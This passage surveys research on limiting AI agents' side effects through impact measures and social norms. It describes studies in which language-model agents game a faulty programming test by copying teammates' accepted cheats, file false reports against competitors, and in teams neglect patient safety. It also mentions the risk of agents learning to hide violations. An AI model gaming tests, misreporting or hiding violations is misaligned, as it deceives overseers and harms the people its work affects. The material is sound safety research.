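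Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give three cases in which "minimize impact" is a poor guide for someone who has to move boxes and might break a vase. She may not have time to move all the boxes without breaking it. The boxes may contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, while nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely. A person handles such cases by predicting what the community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to make similar predictions and to count a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a loss. They don't propose writing one community's norms into the system, because norms vary too much with context.

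Much of the difficulty then lies in the prediction, and the paper doesn't build a predictor. Language models have now learned many norms, but in the *NormAct* tests they often broke a norm until someone stated it. Training an agent to avoid punishment also brings back the risk that it learns to hide its violations.

| | Social norm | Impact limit from an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | A group, through practice or through institutions such as courts | Whoever runs the source and chooses the level |
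| What it counts | Kinds of action in a particular context | The amount of change, whatever the action |
| How it changes | People start to behave or respond differently | Someone edits the registry, the goals or the cap |
| New situations | People predict how others would respond, and may ask a court or an expert | The formula still gives a figure, or the source assumes the worst |
| After a breach | Criticism, exclusion, fines, guilt | A penalty or a smaller remaining budget, if no gate blocked the action |

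Because of these differences, impact limits and social norms can each catch what the other misses. Reading a colleague's private letters breaks a norm but may change nothing that an impact measure tracks. Fifty purchasing agents can each place an order that no norm forbids and together lose more than their company can afford.

The last row matters most for permanent damage. Punishment after the fact can't restore the second team's folder. It can deter a contractor who has future income and a reputation to lose, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such outside penalties seem difficult to apply to AI. A gate suits permanent losses better because it doesn't depend on deterrence.

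### Can anyone measure impact without judging what is good?

Social norms openly express what a group approves of. Some designers of impact measures hoped to avoid such judgments because an impact measure is most useful if the attempt to give an AI system human values has failed. If the measure relies on the same learned values, both safeguards can fail together.

The objection is that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and still let the agent do useful work. The first two are easy to combine. A measure that scores every action except doing nothing just above the cap needs no values, and it prevents every catastrophe the agent could actively cause because the agent never acts. Krakovna, who also doubts that a value-neutral measure can be useful, credited the objection to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, on AXRP.

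An impact measure that ignores what people value has trouble telling important effects from unimportant ones. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, contrasted a hurricane that an agent's ordinary actions happen to shift with one that it deliberately steers into a major city, which a good measure ought to count. The agent rearranges a great deal of air in both cases, and the main difference is that people care about the city. A measure based on random goals has the same trouble if the goals concern physical details, since most of them would be about the positions of air molecules. A measure that ignores value would also discourage very good surprises, which Lindner and colleagues consider unlikely but worth allowing for.

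One reply is that a cap needs only an upper bound on harm. If every catastrophe requires a large change in some simple quantity, limiting that quantity prevents catastrophes without anyone having to define them. The limit might also rule out many good actions, which would make the agent less useful.

Another reply is that some changes matter to almost anyone, whatever they want. Money helps with many goals, and a meteor strike would ruin most of them. On this view, real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many goals, and AUP can detect that. This seems right for extinction or the loss of the power grid, but it doesn't cover a value such as "never cause extreme suffering", which an agent could violate without reducing anyone else's options.

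Another defense of AUP is that it can reflect people's values through how they would respond to the agent's actions. If people would switch off an agent for deleting the folder, the deletion reduces what the agent could later achieve, and AUP penalizes it. This works only if the agent expects people to notice and be able to switch it off. Almost any action slightly changes the chance of shutdown, so AUP could also penalize harmless actions.

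A useful measure therefore probably can't be strictly neutral, but an outside source doesn't need it to be. A more realistic test is whether the figure is easier to get right than a full account of human values. For example, counting the gigabytes that nobody can restore assumes that other people's data matter, and the second team would readily agree that they do.

### Agents that consider other people

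A designer can accept that impact depends on values and measure it by how well other people fare. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its job:

α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × expected future reward of others

The expected future reward is a probability-weighted average over what other people or agents might want, and γ is the discount factor. The "caring coefficients", α₁ and α₂, set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. Because the formula counts other people's prospects, it includes the damage done to them by a helper robot that the agent builds, which AUP can miss.

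In one test, two agents had to make a box in a factory with a single key. Because both worked at the same time, the first agent received α₂ times the second agent's reward throughout the test, rather than as a single term at the end. With α₁ set to 1, the results were as follows.

| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
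| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. By letting the second agent go first, the first agent loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so the behavior changes again when α₂ reaches 1. Even a very small concern for others prevented most of the harm in this case.

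Too much concern for one person can hurt another. In a second example, three agents need to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer route too.

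The formula also rewards an agent for helping, which goes beyond limiting impact. Alamdari and colleagues therefore tried a version that compares people's prospects with what they were at the start and gives no credit for improvements. When agents could move a shared doll, it ended up close to most of them under the original formula. Under the version without credit, it stayed where it was, because any move made things worse for somebody.

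These methods still require information about what other people want, and the paper doesn't explain how to get it. It also notes that people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that an agent penalized when it finishes may have a reason never to finish. The tests used small gridworlds.

People's prospects depend on what they believe as well as on the state of the world. *Epistemic Side Effects* (McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of someone who secretly eats the cake in the fridge while another person still plans to have it after dinner. True statements can also cause harm, as when telling someone during a pandemic that the mall is open sends them into a crowd of sick people. McIlraith argues that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs. On the server, if an agent moved the second team's folder without telling anyone,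 no data would be lost, but the team might spend a day rebuilding work it still had.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) treats norms as useful tools or by-products of considerate behavior. A robot chef in a shared kitchen would clean up and leave some milk because others will need the kitchen and the milk, without needing a rule about either. This differs from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's approach, which relies on the community's judgment to settle what is left unspecified. The considerate robot can handle a case that no norm covers, but only if it accurately estimates what people want. A shared norm gives it some protection when that estimate is wrong.

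### When agents enforce norms on one another

Norms last only if someone responds when people break them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested whether language-model agents could enforce norms by reporting one another. They simulated three competitive settings for 15 rounds each. Marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for votes, chatbots competed to give the answer users preferred, and fishing companies shared a lake that overfishing could empty. Each setting had written norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. A report could lead to an agent's removal, after which it earned nothing.

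Half the agents in each simulation were non-compliant. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. They produced others with prompts that told the agents to win at all costs, and some of these prompts told them to abuse the reports to do so.

The simplest rule removed every agent that anyone reported. Under this rule, the agents trained on bad data filed false reports against their competitors, although nobody had trained them to. In the social media and chatbot settings, compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as non-compliant ones. In the fishery, agents of the same kind filed mostly accurate reports, probably because a competitor's overfishing reduced their own future catch.

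Ye and Steinhardt then tried stricter rules. A small language model could check each report first, and the system could also remove anyone whose report failed the check. The other approach was to keep a reliability score for each agent:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of confirmed reports, f is the number of rejected ones, and k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. The system checks an accused agent only when the scores of those who reported it add up to at least 2/3. Each further false report counts more heavily than the one before. With k at 3, an agent with ten confirmed and ten false reports has a score of 12/178, or about 0.07, so it would have to report the same competitor ten times to trigger a check. If every false report counted equally, its score would be about 0.28 and three reports would be enough.

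The table shows how well each rule separated violators from compliant agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns give scores for agents trained on bad data, and the last gives the lowest score across all 12 combinations of setting and type of non-compliant agent.

| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
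| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| Reliability score, equal penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| Reliability score, escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

The best rule wrongly removed half as many compliant agents as the simplest one when both caught violators at the same rate. Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports. But it treated honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse, and it did worse than chance with agents trained on bad data in the chatbot setting.

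The simulations included only clearly good and clearly bad agents, and a language model judged which ones had broken a norm. A more expensive model agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test agents that try to fool the model checking the reports. Still, the results matter for any impact source that relies on reports from other agents, because a competitor can get another agent blocked by reporting an exaggerated figure.

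### How norms decay among agents

Agents can also stop following norms when they see others break them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

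Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the problem was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it. To separate the effects, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record. The first accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. But models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

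Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission, much as people follow what others in their group do. The record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which may explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

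The effect of a warning depended on its timing. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already labeled as accepted in the record.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Yet on the next problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The behavior lasted longer within a single conversation. There, on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

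All the tasks were programming problems, so they don't show how agents treat rules about damage. But the results suggest a weakness in limits that rely on an agent's cooperation. Agents may stop heeding a warning about deleting folders once a shared log shows that another agent deleted one and the system accepted it, whereas a cap in a gate stays at 0.1 however many agents try to exceed it.

### Who is responsible in a team?

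Every member of a team can know a rule and leave it to someone else to uphold. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but reaching 95% would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

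Teams of the most capable model, Mythos Preview, built programs with a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent would not have predicted either result.

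The sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed sick patients or try to fix it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on human bystanders. The link between these behaviors and the gap was much weaker in the news task.

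Neither having agents review one another's work nor telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety reliably helped. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average safety score in the sepsis task by 26 points. A safety document from the manager raised it by 15 points. The programmers didn't test the program more often after receiving the document, so it apparently worked by making them more cautious. Using both measures raised the score by 32 points and worked most reliably across models.

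The goals conflicted, so each gain in safety meant treating more patients at a higher cost. The study uses a single agent's choice as the standard, and someone could reasonably prefer a different balance. It also tested only Claude models. Even so, the results are a reason to put a named person or agent in charge of a shared impact budget, with the authority to stop work that would exceed it.

### Using norms and limits together

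In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning (2019)*, an agent estimates another's losses by imagining that they had swapped places. The paper describes such methods as likely complementary to reducing impact, and norms probably are too. On the server, a norm could require agents to ask a folder's owner before deleting it, while a gate capped the amount of data they could permanently destroy. The cap would still protect the second team if an agent ignored the norm or was wrong about who owned the folder.

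Cases where impact limits and social norms disagree are good ones to refer to a person. Clearing the cache just before the disk fills up has a very high AUP score but breaks no norm, so an administrator could approve it. Opening a colleague's private folder has almost no measured impact, but an agent should ask first.

Norm enforcement could also improve the impact figures. If the second team reported that it had lost a week's work to a supposedly recoverable deletion, the source could check the report and raise the charge for similar deletions. A reliability score would keep a rival from raising charges with false reports. The system could also give an agent a smaller budget after a confirmed breach, so that even an agent with no reputation or income to lose would face a consequence.

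Agents readily copied what the shared log showed, so designers need to take some care with it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading. A designer could keep the full log for auditors and show agents only approvals that a second check had confirmed.

Norms also take time to form. When agents first gain a new ability, such as moving all of a company's files between cloud providers, nobody may know yet what counts as acceptable. A strict limit can restrict the damage in the meantime, and people can loosen it for particular actions once they agree on how agents should carry them out.
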